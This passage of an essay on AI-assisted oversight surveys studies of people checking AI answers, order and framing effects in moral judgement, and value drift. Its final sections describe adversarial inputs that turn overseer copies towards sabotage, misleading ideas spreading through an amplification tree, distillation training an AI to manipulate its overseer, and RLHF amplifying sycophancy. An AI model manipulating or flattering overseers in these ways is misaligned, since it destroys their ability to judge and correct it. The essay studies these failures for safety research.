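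The main experiment by Recchia and colleagues tested whether people can find errors when they do look closely. They recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom to answer 48 two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be right. They then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that GPT-4 was usually, but not always, right, and gave a new estimate. They gave a final estimate after about 20 minutes of online research. Half of the participants also received six AI-written questions to guide their research, a little like subquestions in an amplification tree.

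GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Participants got 74% right without the research guidance and 73% with it, so they would have done at least as well by accepting every answer. Their confidence in GPT-4's answers rose after the research, even when the answers were wrong. Many participants said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as support for its answer. Subject experts later judged that only 39% of the guidance questions written for the wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

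Finding no contradiction is a fair reason to be somewhat more confident in a single claim. But a well-calibrated person's average confidence in false claims should not rise after research, so this result is more worrying than a simple failure to spot errors. However, GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 of the questions, and those may have been unusually misleading. The research also had some value, since participants moved towards the AI's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right. Recchia and colleagues tested lay people, an old model and simple forms of help, and they say little can be learned from their results about the promise of AI-assisted oversight more broadly.

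They also reanalysed an influential 2022 study by Bowman and colleagues, in which people working with an AI beat both unaided people and the AI alone. On general-knowledge questions, participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the AI, and those who asked it nothing did best. The simplest explanation is that people answered when they already knew and otherwise deferred to the AI. This strategy works while people still know some things the AI does not, but H would have nothing to contribute to a plan entirely beyond H's knowledge. A second task, based on long stories, showed no such pattern, so deference may not explain the whole result.

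Repeated checks help only if their failures are fairly independent. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) accounts for human mistakes in its guarantees, which depend on how often a check passes a false claim and how often the person carries it out wrongly. Suppose each happens at most 10% of the time. A false claim then survives one check at most 20% of the time, and three independent checks at most 0.8% of the time. But if the person gets all three checks wrong because they misunderstand the same concept, the false claim could still survive 10% of the time or more.

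H might instead learn from experience when to trust the AI. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss five reasoning questions with an assistant that was always right, always wrong or right half the time. When people saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to rely on the assistant that was always right 67% of the time and the one that was always wrong 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the assistant that was always wrong persuaded them 48% of the time, no less often than the one that was always right. But if a transit line takes 20 years to build, H would approve many more plans before learning whether the first one worked.

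### When AI help does improve human judgement

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest positive result, on the narrower task of checking 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini model for factual accuracy. An AI checker was right 87.7% of the time, and majority votes of human raters were right 80.6% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

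The researchers then tried different kinds of AI help on the uncertain sentences. Showing people the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. This evidence helped when the verdict they couldn't see was right and did no detectable harm when that verdict was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict made people rely on the AI too much, and they did worse than unassisted raters when it was wrong. With evidence-only help and majority voting, the combined system reached 91.3%.

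This partly answers Armstrong, since people benefited from the quotations even though the AI chose which ones to show. But they were judging single sentences, and the quotations came from websites that existed independently of the AI. A forecast of how an unprecedented economic plan would unfold has no such source to quote. The evidence also no longer helped when the researchers returned to the same pool of raters, who were now more practised. Showing them the AI's full analysis, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

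Jain and colleagues expect people to remain necessary, partly because humans are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. That seems right for preferences people already have, but it is less reassuring when the AI's description of a plan helps create the preference, the case that worries Armstrong.

In *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*, Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people with medical training or clinical experience to answer medical licensing questions before and after reading an AI analysis. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 57.5%, but in 2.81% of cases people switched from a right answer to a wrong one. People who had started with the right answer abandoned it 10.3% of the time when the AI was wrong, and 5.6% of the time even when it was right. One participant abandoned a right answer after the AI stressed that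 earwax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss, although the patient reported hearing well. The study did not show people the same facts in different words, so it cannot prove that wording caused these changes. If H responded as these participants did, H would do much better with the AI than without it, but a small bias could still pass into the training data.

AI critics can also raise problems that people miss. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 expert scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and related journals. AI reviewers raised more significant issues than the best human reviewer, but their criticisms were correct 6 to 10 percentage points less often. An expert can discard the false criticisms, but H can do so only while understanding the subject. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests in four games where every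 oversight method succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger.

### Judgements that fail together

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute consider a similar problem in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. In their scenario, AI agents do the research meant to show whether the next, more capable agent is safe to use, and people review the results. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the final assessment could be convincing and badly wrong even if the agents are not secretly working towards goals of their own.

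Tasks can be crisp, with clear criteria for success, or fuzzy, without them. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise, such as saying whether a picture contains a bus. The dangerous ones are those "for which human judgement is systematically flawed", such as deciding how much an experiment on one AI reveals about another. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents may also make mistakes that reviewers do not think to look for, because no human researcher would make them. Some correct arguments may use concepts that people cannot follow at all.

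Even sound research can add up to a false conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each giving evidence that a new AI is safe. For illustration, suppose each paper has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance is at least 10%. A reviewer could check each paper carefully, miss the shared assumption, and underestimate the chance that all ten mislead by a factor of a million.

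The reports that H receives in amplification could easily fail together like this, because they come from copies of one AI. But Jain and colleagues got their improvement because people and the AI tended to struggle with different sentences. H does think differently from the copies, but learns about the plan mainly from their reports.

Splitting the problem into smaller questions may not remove the difficulty. Bowkis and colleagues point out that some subquestions will still need fuzzy judgement, including how relevant each piece of evidence is. Someone then has to combine the answers, which are often probabilities connected in hidden ways. Existing oversight methods, including iterated amplification, have no good way to do this. In science, later experiments often expose and correct mistakes, as they did with the ether that physicists once thought carried light, but a society that adopts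 a bad plan may not get another try.

Their argument is conceptual, and they did not measure how often these failures happen. They accept that splitting a task helps whenever the pieces are easier to judge than the whole, but they leave open how often that is true. They suggest testing it on problems that experts can grade but non-experts cannot, much as Recchia and colleagues did with law and surgery.

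### Arguments that a computer can check

People can safely accept some results that they could never have produced or even followed. In December 2026, AI agents at Google DeepMind proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which predicts statistics about number systems where whole numbers can factor in more than one way. According to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026), the main paper is 191 pages long and proves that a certain average equals exactly 2, as the conjecture predicted in 1984. The agents also wrote the main theorems of this paper and a companion paper in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and the proofs passed without extra assumptions.

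Lean can check a proof without anyone having to find it persuasive. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, but that is much less work than judging the proof. A checker also makes an unreliable AI useful. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas et al., 2026) describes an agent that solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. The agent's bad proofs did no harm because Lean rejected them. In amplification, by contrast, a bad plan that H approves becomes an example for the next AI to imitate.

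Parts of a large plan could have the same protection. A computer could check that a train timetable never puts two trains on the same stretch of track, or that a budget adds up under stated assumptions. It could not check whether a faster journey justifies demolishing a street, because nobody has written down a standard for that.

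## Can human judgement be trusted on moral and philosophical questions nobody has faced?

In 2018 Wei Dai gave an example of a moral question with no real precedent. Someone playing a game on a very powerful computer discovers that it has accidentally evolved a species of creatures that seem to be sentient. May the player shut the game down?

Dai then varied the case. The player might save the game first, with or without intending to resume it. If saving is impossible, the player might still recreate the same creatures from the number that seeded the game's random events. Identical creatures might be living in other copies of the game around the galaxy, or in a second copy on the same computer. More generally, is it enough for the player to prevent the creatures' suffering, or should the player give them happier lives than they would otherwise have had?

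Death, as people know it, ends someone's experiences, destroys a unique individual and removes any chance of that individual's return. These questions are hard because in the game those effects can occur separately, whereas people can be sure that killing is wrong without ever having to decide which of them makes it wrong.

One commenter tried to settle most of the cases with a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who objects to the irreversible destruction of unique knowledge and perspectives. Under this principle, the player must save the game and leave some chance of resuming it, but may delete an identical copy if its resources are needed elsewhere. Dai replied with a case in which two isolated computers each house one creature, and the first creature can blow up the second computer for a small reward. The principle seems to allow the killing, because the first creature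 never had access to the second's knowledge and so loses nothing. If the first creature can instead read the second's thoughts, and the second is suffering terribly with no end in sight, the principle seems to forbid ending that suffering, because doing so would destroy a unique record.

The commenter answered that the principle was never meant to cover every imaginable case. That is a fair defence of a rule of thumb, but in amplification the AI would learn from H's judgements and might extend the rule to cases H never considered. Dai was very unsure but leaned towards counting the creatures' experiences, in which case shutting down the game might be right only if their remaining lives would contain more bad than good.

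### Why refusing to act is not a safe default

A cautious player might leave the game running. Dai objects that if shutting it down is in fact permissible, this could waste resources that would create more value elsewhere. Suppose there is a probability p that the creatures matter morally, that ending their lives would lose value L if they do, and that the computer could otherwise produce value C. On a simple expected-value view, keeping the game running is better only if

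p × L > C

The player doesn't know p or L, so leaving the game on is a bet that their product is large. If the creatures are suffering, L could be negative.

The example is weaker than Dai suggests if it involves only one game on one computer, because the player could save the game, pause it and think for a year while losing almost nothing. But nobody can pause an economy, and if such games filled a large share of the world's computers, a rule against ever shutting them down would keep those computers from being used for anything else. Dai worries more generally that a cautious AI facing many such questions could become paralysed, or choose a long series of poor options because each one looks safe.

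### Gut reactions and reflection

Dai listed moral and philosophical reflection among humanity's built-in safety mechanisms. Another commenter felt instead that reflection goes astray and gut reactions keep it in check. For example, someone's theory of society might imply that killing a whole class of people would bring about a golden age, and a gut feeling that this is far too much killing might be all that stops them.

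Dai answered that gut reactions were formed on a very narrow range of experience and cannot be trusted outside it. Both points can be true, because they are about different kinds of cases. When someone proposes mass murder, only the justification is new, and human emotions and traditions have had a long time to respond to killing. No comparable history has shaped anyone's reaction to deleting one of two identical creatures.

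Dai accepts that intuition and reasoning can check each other, and the psychologist Joshua Greene also thinks people need both. In *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2013), he compares the moral brain to a camera, with gut reactions as the automatic settings and conscious reasoning as the manual mode, which is more flexible but less efficient.

The value of a mutual check depends on how accurate each side is. Suppose intuition and reasoning are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, with independent errors. They are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4%, so when they agree, they are wrong only about 6% of the time. They disagree on the other 32% of questions, which H still has to answer.

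Suppose intuition does no better than a coin toss because the question is so new. Intuition and reasoning then agree on the right answer 40% of the time and on the wrong one 10% of the time. When they agree, the error rate is 20%, the same as with reasoning alone, and half of the questions remain undecided. So if Dai is right about gut reactions, the check stops helping on the questions where H most needs it. It could do even worse if intuition and reasoning share a bias.

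### Why philosophical mistakes may last

On entirely new questions, then, people must rely mostly on explicit reasoning. The main reason for optimism is that explicit reasoning has a good record in new environments. Dai's reservation is that experiments and practical results can correct mistakes in science and technology, but philosophy has no equivalent. A bad theory of personal identity can therefore last for centuries. In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog is fairly hopeful about using AI for philosophy but says the biggest part of the challenge is that answers to philosophical questions are generally unverifiable.

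In a 2025 exchange with Geoffrey Irving, Dai added that philosophy is path-dependent, meaning that the conclusions people reach depend on which ideas they happened to accept earlier. In Dai's view, people readily adopt mistaken philosophical ideas and are then hard to talk out of them. Dai's examples are the split of Western philosophy into analytic and continental traditions, and the confident disagreements among analytic philosophers, who seldom change their minds. Dai hopes that humanity still makes progress in the long run, by some process nobody understands well, but suspects the process is fragile.

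Human judgement on such questions is also slow. Dai pointed to formal theories of rational choice and of learning from evidence that looked like solutions until closer study showed their flaws. Irving was more hopeful that people could use imperfect theories within known limits. But if a flaw takes decades to find and a round of amplification takes months, H could endorse a theory and several generations of AI could learn it before anyone notices the flaw.

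Lasting disagreement is only weak evidence of path dependence, since people might also disagree because the questions are hard or because they started with different values. The trolley problem, a family of cases about whether to kill one person to save several, provides a more specific example. In one version, the side track loops back towards the five people in danger, so the trolley stops only because it hits the one person on the loop. Many moral philosophers think diverting the trolley there is permissible. In 2008 one philosopher conjectured that they think so because the case first appeared in print alongside a milder one. When people in an online test saw a very similar looping case first, they split about evenly on it. But when Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman took a preliminary look at published papers on the problem, they found no strong relation between the order in which authors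 presented the cases and the views those authors reached.

Amplification could make path dependence worse. In academic philosophy, a mistaken school usually has rivals that continue to develop other ideas. If every judge in the tree is a copy of one H, they all belong to the same school. An early verdict also becomes training data, so the AI copies that help H with the next question may already give answers that assume it is correct.

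One researcher who disagreed with Dai thought that over the past few centuries, philosophical progress had improved the world faster than technology had pushed people into situations their values could not handle, but then conceded that this was not a very good argument, because people whose ancestors' values had become corrupted would say the same thing. Dai has continued to press the issue, including in an interview with the research group Forethought that covered whether the wisdom of the most advanced AIs will inevitably lag behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science.

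### The order of cases affects professional philosophers too

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, found that changing the order of moral cases shifted professional philosophers' verdicts about as much as other people's. This suggests that training in careful reasoning does not protect people from arbitrary influences, since philosophers should benefit most if it did.

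Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) then tried to eliminate the effect in *Philosophers’ biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, which compared 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone judged a case called Switch, in which someone diverts a runaway boxcar from five people onto a side track, where it kills one. They also judged one of two harsher cases. In Push, someone saves the five by pushing a hiker into the boxcar's path, and in Drop, someone saves them by opening a trapdoor under the victim. Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

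Only 24% of participants who saw Switch first gave Push and Switch the same rating, compared with 45% of those who saw Switch second. For Drop and Switch, the figures were 46% and 70%. Most of the change was in the ratings of Switch, which averaged 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, on either side of the neutral point of 4.

These percentages come from different people, but random assignment should give both groups about the same share of equal ratings if order affected nobody's answer. The 21-point gap for Push and Switch therefore means that at least roughly a fifth of people would have answered differently if they had seen the cases in the other order. The share could be higher, because people who would have changed in opposite directions cancel out.

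Expertise did not reduce the effect. Among professors specialising in ethics, 26% gave equal ratings when Switch came first and 56% when it came second. For the other philosophers, the figures were 42% and 52%. The comparison included only 99 ethicists and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so it does not show that ethicists are especially easy to sway. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on these questions were no more resistant.

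Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and other versions of each case, and they had to wait 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case compared with 49, but the order effect was no smaller for them.

Wording had an even larger effect. In another case, a disease was expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 of them for certain, and the other had a one-in-four chance of saving all 800, so each would save 200 on average. When the options described how many people would be saved, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble. When they described the same outcomes as deaths, 79% did.

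The most worrying result for amplification came from the 2012 study, because it concerned general principles. After judging the cases, participants said whether it is worse to kill someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect. Of the philosophers who had seen Switch first, 62% said it was worse, compared with 46% of those who had seen Push first. When the researchers ordered two pairs of cases to influence answers in the same direction, the gap widened to 70% against 28%. The order of the cases seems to have shaped the philosophers' verdicts, which then shaped the principles they endorsed. If H did this, the principle could affect the answers to thousands of later questions.

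But the 2015 study did not reproduce that result. The two figures were 59% and 62%, a small difference in the opposite direction to the original. Only 66 philosophers were in conditions close to the original study's, too few for a proper comparison. The effect on verdicts is therefore much better established than the effect on principles.

### How much the order effects should worry us

One defence of the participants is that seeing Push first may draw their attention to a morally relevant feature of Switch, that somebody acts and a person dies. If so, they are rating Switch differently for a reason. This could explain some of the effect among people new to the problem, but 77% of the philosophers already knew the problem, and that did not make their ratings more stable.

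The effect of wording might also be rational, because "200 people will be saved" could mean that at least 200 will be saved, which would make the certain option more attractive. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that this reading should affect the second case as much as the first. But participants' second answers moved towards those that people gave to the opposite wording, as if the first case had served as an anchor. Schwitzgebel and Cushman leave open that another rational explanation might work.

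A later study, Horvath and Wiegmann's *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, found some benefit from expertise. It tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one case, a man could divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Laypeople's answers depended significantly on whether the question mentioned saving the swimmers or killing the fisherman, but philosophers' answers did not. The philosophers were still vulnerable to the saved-or-die wording in a case like the disease one, and the overall difference between the groups was not significant. According to a reply in the discussion below the article, the shark result would not survive a correction for testing several effects at once. Expertise may therefore protect against some framing effects, but nobody could have predicted which ones.

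Some human judgements also appeared fairly stable in the experiments. Only 2% of participants rated Switch as worse than Push or Drop. The order of the scenarios changed how bad the actions seemed and whether people saw any difference between them, but it rarely reversed the ranking. Voters' preferences between chatbot answers were similarly steady.

H could reflect on a question for far longer than 98 seconds. Amplification also makes it easy to test for order effects, because two copies of H can see the same cases in opposite orders. If their verdicts differ, developers know the question is unsettled, but not which verdict to use.

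### Are unfamiliar cases especially dangerous?

The philosopher Edouard Machery thinks that strange cases cause much of the trouble. In *Philosophy Within Its Proper Bounds* (2017), he accepts that people are good at telling right from wrong in ordinary circumstances. But in his view, philosophers' imaginary cases are unusual, separate things that normally go together, and mix irrelevant details with the point at issue. Dai's game certainly has the first two features.

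Machery argues that people's verdicts on most of the cases researchers have tested are unreliable, because they vary with the order in which the cases are presented, the wording or the background of the person judging. He thinks verdicts on untested cases are probably no better, so philosophers should suspend judgement about a case unless they know it is an exception. He admits that the individual effects are rarely very large, but argues that they can add up.

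Herman Cappelen's *Experimental Philosophy Without Intuitions* challenges this position to explain what is wrong with judgements about philosophical cases if they are just ordinary judgements, and ordinary judgements are mostly sound. Machery's answer relies on the disturbing features of the cases, but he calls his account of those features speculative. Other critics argue that some famous cases, such as Gettier cases, don't need to have these features. In a Gettier case, someone has a justified belief that is true only by luck, such as a belief about the time based on a stopped clock that happens to be right. Machery notes that people from different demographic groups seem to agree about Gettier cases.

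These objections make it harder to dismiss judgements about all unusual cases together, but they don't show that H would judge the game well. The more serious problem for amplification is Machery's advice to suspend judgement. A philosopher can do that indefinitely with the trolley problem, but if H does it with the game, some default rule will determine whether the creatures go on living.

Greene instead advises relying more on conscious reasoning when a problem is unfamiliar. Dale (2020) sets out Greene's argument in *Neurons and normativity* before criticising it. Greene argues that gut reactions work well only when trial and error has shaped them, through evolution, culture or a person's own life. Reasoning is slower but can work through a new situation. He calls a problem unfamiliar if people have "inadequate evolutionary, cultural, or personal experience" of it, and suggests climate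 change, global poverty and trolley cases as examples.

Greene also uses brain scans to argue that judgements based on strict rules come from emotion, while judgements based on the best overall consequences come from reasoning. If so, people should favour judging by consequences on unfamiliar problems. Dale doubts the brain evidence, partly because one region Greene assigns to reasoning is mainly associated with emotion. Developers could accept Greene's advice about reasoning without accepting that reasoning favours judging by overall consequences.

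Dale's main objection is that nobody can say which problems are unfamiliar. Greene treats learning to drive as unfamiliar, but a new driver can already judge distances and coordinate hands and eyes, and remembers years of riding in cars. Every decision is also new in some way. Familiarity varies from person to person too: a climate scientist's daughter may have thought about climate change all her life. People could try to judge their own familiarity, but Dale doubts that they know their own minds well enough.

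This is a good objection to a sharp dividing line between familiar and unfamiliar questions, but amplification might only need to treat unfamiliarity as a matter of degree. The differences between people also matter less when there is only one H, with one life history. Developers could measure unfamiliarity by the ratio of induced to natural frequency for each kind of question. But they would still face Dale's problem when deciding what kind of question each one is. The same act can prompt the question "May I switch off this computer?", which people answer every day, or "May I delete one of two identical sentient creatures?", which has never come up.

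Greene offers disagreement as another warning sign. If two people agree on the facts but have conflicting intuitions about what to do, at least one of those intuitions is wrong, and both people should be less confident. Dale replies that people disagree about familiar problems too. In amplification, intuitions could also be wrong without any disagreement, since copies of one H might all agree on a strange question only because they have the same blind spot.

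Another philosopher, Peter Railton, is more optimistic about intuition and describes a defence lawyer whose instincts, developed over a career, help her win a murder trial. But a lawyer sees how juries respond, while H would get no such feedback from the game. Greene's preferred alternative, reasoning, gets no feedback on new moral questions either. Schwitzgebel and Cushman suggest that training with feedback is a more promising way to reduce bias than reflection, but for many moral questions nobody knows what the feedback should be.

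### When does a changed verdict count as learning?

Suppose the overseer H decides in round three that it is acceptable for the player to shut down the game after saving it, but decides in round twelve that this would be wrong. H may have learned something or may have drifted, and we can't tell which from the two verdicts alone. If drift is a change that the original overseer would not endorse on good reflection, then telling it apart from learning depends on what counts as good reflection and whether such reflection leads to a single answer.

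A commenter objected to Dai that people cannot be wrong about their own values. If that is true, there is nothing to find out, and H simply had one value in round three and another in round twelve.

Order effects are a problem for this view even if there are no moral facts. A reader of Horvath and Wiegmann's article suggested that intuitions about cases reveal people's commitments, not moral truths. The reply was that biases would still matter, because they could hide those commitments from the people who hold them. If H would have given the opposite verdict after seeing the same cases in another order, the verdict is poor evidence of what H values.

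If moral facts hold regardless of anyone's opinion, a change in H's values counts as learning when it brings them closer to those facts and as drift when it takes them further away. H's original values then have no special authority, so even a very large change could be an improvement.

It is hard to know what the moral facts are. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) examines arguments that evolution shaped human values without tracking moral truth. Dale and Saad compare this to discovering that a pill gave you the belief that baobab trees are native to Australia. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. In one of their examples, people are biased against digital minds because of the kinds of cooperation available to their ancestors. If so, H's early willingness to shut down the game might be a mistake that the later refusal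 corrects. The most ambitious arguments conclude that all human values are hopelessly mistaken, in which case nobody could tell learning from drift, but Dale and Saad consider these arguments arguably the least plausible.

Another approach defines the right values as those a person would reach through some ideal process of reflection. Dale and Saad describe someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong. If that person would give up the belief after reflecting with full information, the belief was mistaken by the person's own standard. This approach answers the objection that values cannot be mistaken by their own standard, and it fits the definition of drift most closely.

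The standard works best if reflection leads to the same conclusion wherever it starts. An H who begins by thinking about duplicate creatures might conclude that only unique individuals matter, while an H who begins with suffering might conclude that every copy counts. If both could reason carefully and still disagree, each would call the other's conclusion drift. The experiments give some reason to doubt that different routes always lead to the same conclusion, though they don't show that such disagreement would remain after long reflection. A cautious version of the standard would treat a verdict as settled only if H reaches it by every reasonable route, which could leave many of the hardest questions open.

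The ideal process also has to include the right experiences. The journalist Christopher Hitchens thought waterboarding was an acceptable way to interrogate people, but he quickly changed his mind after undergoing it himself. Most people would call this learning, although he presumably already knew that it was very unpleasant. But experience can also produce a change that looks like corruption. One participant in the discussion with Dai imagined everyone permanently taking pleasant drugs with no side effects, and doubted that they would ever check whether this was what they had wanted. The people on the drugs might endorse the change as sincerely as Hitchens endorsed his. The important difference seems to be that Hitchens could still compare his old view with his new one and argue about both, while the people on the drugs might lose interest in doing so.

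A third view is that some moral questions have no answer until somebody chooses one. In the 2025 discussion, one participant distinguished questions whose answers exist but take a lot of work to find from questions that people have to settle by weighing their intuitions against each other. They put ethics in the second group, and saw choosing how to deliberate as a separate problem from making debate work technically.

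Even on this view, a change can go wrong. The same participant worried that humanity could waste most of the future's value by choosing the wrong kind of moral deliberation. If the status of the game creatures is a matter for people to decide, the answer should not depend on the order of questions in a training run. Another commenter pointed out that people may need to agree on which ways of deliberating they endorse before they hand such questions to agents smarter than themselves.

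People who hold these views could agree on many cases without agreeing about morality. None of them should accept "I happened to see Push first" as a reason for a verdict. Developers could therefore tell H what seems to have changed its verdict and ask whether it still stands by the new one. They could also ask fresh copies of H the same question with the cases in a different order or the summary reworded. If the new verdict disappears, the change was probably drift.

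A stable verdict could still be wrong, as Schwitzgebel noted when a reader suggested telling philosophers about order effects and letting them reconsider. He thought this might reduce the effect, but might also strengthen it by making people more anxious to be consistent. An H who has always ignored digital minds might keep ignoring them regardless of the order of the questions or the explanations given.

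Developers could also make the opposite mistake of treating every surprising verdict as drift. An episode of Forethought's interview podcast discusses how rejecting moral conclusions because they seem weird to humans could lock in something mediocre. If H's first verdict on the game was wrong, a rule that reversed any later change would keep the error in every round.

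## What happens when an input misleads the overseer?

H can also fail on questions well within H's competence if the question or the accompanying reports are misleading enough. Christiano calls such an input an attack, which he defines as a series of messages that makes a person stop cooperating with whoever is asking. Cooperating here means being honest, volunteering useful information and following instructions. Christiano's example is a clever argument that convinces a copy of him to sabotage the group's work.

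A sentence that reliably turns H against the group is an attack even if it appeared by accident in a report on train fares. This differs from an ordinary error, because a copy of H who adds up the fares wrongly is still trying to help, while a copy trying to sabotage the group will use the same skills against it. Most of the evidence concerns milder inputs, which change people's verdicts without making them uncooperative. These may matter just as much for value drift, because the next AI learns the verdict either way.

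### Why copies can outvote bad luck but not a bad argument

Some failures are unrelated to the question. Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. He uses the term "reliability amplification" for combining several copies of H to make such failures rarer. In a simple version, three copies discuss a question, each proposes an answer, and they vote. If each copy fails independently with probability ε, the chance that at least two fail is about 3ε², so a failure rate of 1% falls to about 0.03%.

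Amplification needs some correction like this because failures add up. An answer built on ten subanswers, each wrong 1% of the time, is wrong nearly 10% of the time. If each subanswer is wrong with probability ε, a three-way vote on every subanswer lowers the answer's error rate to about 10 × 3ε² = 30ε². Starting from 1%, this gives 0.3% after one round and 0.03% after two. Starting from 5%, it gives about 7% after one round and keeps rising. The error rate stays the same at ε = 1/30, or about 3.3%, so voting reduces errors over successive rounds only if H's initial error rate is below that.

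These figures are a best case, because sound copies may fail to recognise each other's answers as sound. Christiano imagines a question with 99 good answers and one bad one, from which each copy picks at random. If the copies cannot tell which answers are good, voting cannot reduce the failure rate below 1%. A bad copy who was much cleverer than the others might also persuade them.

Larger groups do even better against independent errors. If 11 judges each err 10% of the time, the chance that at least six are wrong is

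Σ C(11, k) × 0.1ᵏ × 0.9¹¹⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.0003, for k from 6 to 11

or about 0.03%. But if one argument persuades all 11, the vote adds nothing, and copies of one person will tend to fall for the same arguments. Suppose 1% of questions come with an argument that works on H every time. A majority of 11 copies is then wrong about 1.03% of the time, and a majority of a million copies is still wrong 1% of the time.

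Voting can even magnify the effect of an argument that sways each copy only slightly. Suppose each copy has a 45% chance of approving a certain bad plan, and a misleading report raises this to 55%. In a majority vote of 101 copies, the plan's chance of approval rises from about 16% to about 84%.

Christiano proposes security amplification as a remedy for attacks, which he does not expect voting to stop. It aims to make a group harder to mislead than any of its members by showing each member only part of the input.

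### Many consultations, many chances to fail

Rare failures matter because amplification consults H, or a model of H, so often. If each consultation has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in a million independent consultations is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

With ten million consultations, a failure is almost certain. If failures are random, a three-way vote on every question cuts the risk for a million questions to about three in a million. If particular inputs cause them, the vote leaves that risk at 63%. The risk then depends on the number of different inputs, since asking the same harmless question a million times exposes H to nothing new.

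Developers could search for attacks in advance. Christiano would be surprised if a search through 100 million randomly chosen questions found an attack that worked on a careful overseer. If the search found nothing, developers could be 95% confident that attacks make up fewer than about three in 100 million such questions, but a billion questions could still contain up to 30. The search would also provide little evidence about later rounds, where the questions come from a different mix and the reports come from an AI that has had practice at winning H's approval.

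### How a wrong idea travels through the tree

One misled copy may do only local damage. In the holiday example, the copy asked about obstacles returns a single sentence about passports. If that sentence is false, H wrongly rules Bali in or out, but the other branches are unaffected. The damage can spread if the copy's answer also contains the argument that misled it. H reads the argument, finds it convincing for the same reasons, and writes new subquestions that assume it is true. Those subquestions can carry the idea into unrelated branches.

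Whether the idea keeps spreading depends on how many copies see it and what fraction of them believe it. If each convinced copy passes the idea to four others and half of them accept it, the number of newly convinced copies doubles at every step and passes 1,000 after ten. If only a fifth accept it, the idea dies out after convincing about five copies on average, including the first. The acceptance rate could be high among copies of H, since they would all apply the same test and the idea has passed it once. A copy working on a different question might still notice that the idea is odd or irrelevant, so the rate may be below 100%.

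Ideas that copies are inclined to repeat will become common in the group whether or not they are true, and Christiano also worries that some of these ideas could steer the group's decisions.

The group can also go wrong when nobody in it has been misled. Suppose one copy works out what the user wants, and another works out which action would best achieve it. Each task is reasonable, but together they produce a system that pursues its own guess about the user's wishes without keeping the user in control. Christiano thinks that H would need to understand this kind of problem to avoid it, and that being sensible would not be enough.

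### Misleading answers that nobody intended

The misleading input described so far could be an accident. In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, Armstrong explains how the training loop could make such inputs more common without any copy plotting against H. Suppose H asks several copies for a plan, gives each a different starting point, and stops as soon as one produces a plan H likes. Distillation then trains the next AI to produce plans that H accepts quickly. Armstrong expects the AI to become extremely good at manipulating H after a few more rounds.

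A small calculation shows what his argument depends on. Let a be the chance that H approves a sound plan and b the chance that H approves a misleading one. If the next AI reproduces the mix of plans that H approved, then

new odds of a misleading plan = old odds × b/a

If 10% of plans are misleading at first, and H approves them twice as often as sound ones, their share rises to 18% after one round, 31% after two and 64% after four. If H approves misleading plans half as often, their share shrinks just as steadily. So selection is dangerous only where H approves misleading plans more often than sound ones, and helpful elsewhere.

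Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a more general result. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard method of training an AI on people's preferences, and sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. Suppose an AI drafts N answers and returns the one with the highest predicted approval. The share of answers with some bad feature then changes by

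N × Cov(g, Uᴺ⁻¹)

where g is 1 for answers with the feature and 0 for the rest, and U is the fraction of the AI's possible answers that score no higher. The share rises if the feature is overrepresented among the highest-scoring answers. For instance, if a tenth of the drafts are misleading but these are the tenth that people like best, choosing the best of ten drafts returns a misleading one 65% of the time. Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty that would stop agreement with false beliefs from increasing. Developers can apply such a penalty only to a fault they already know how to measure.

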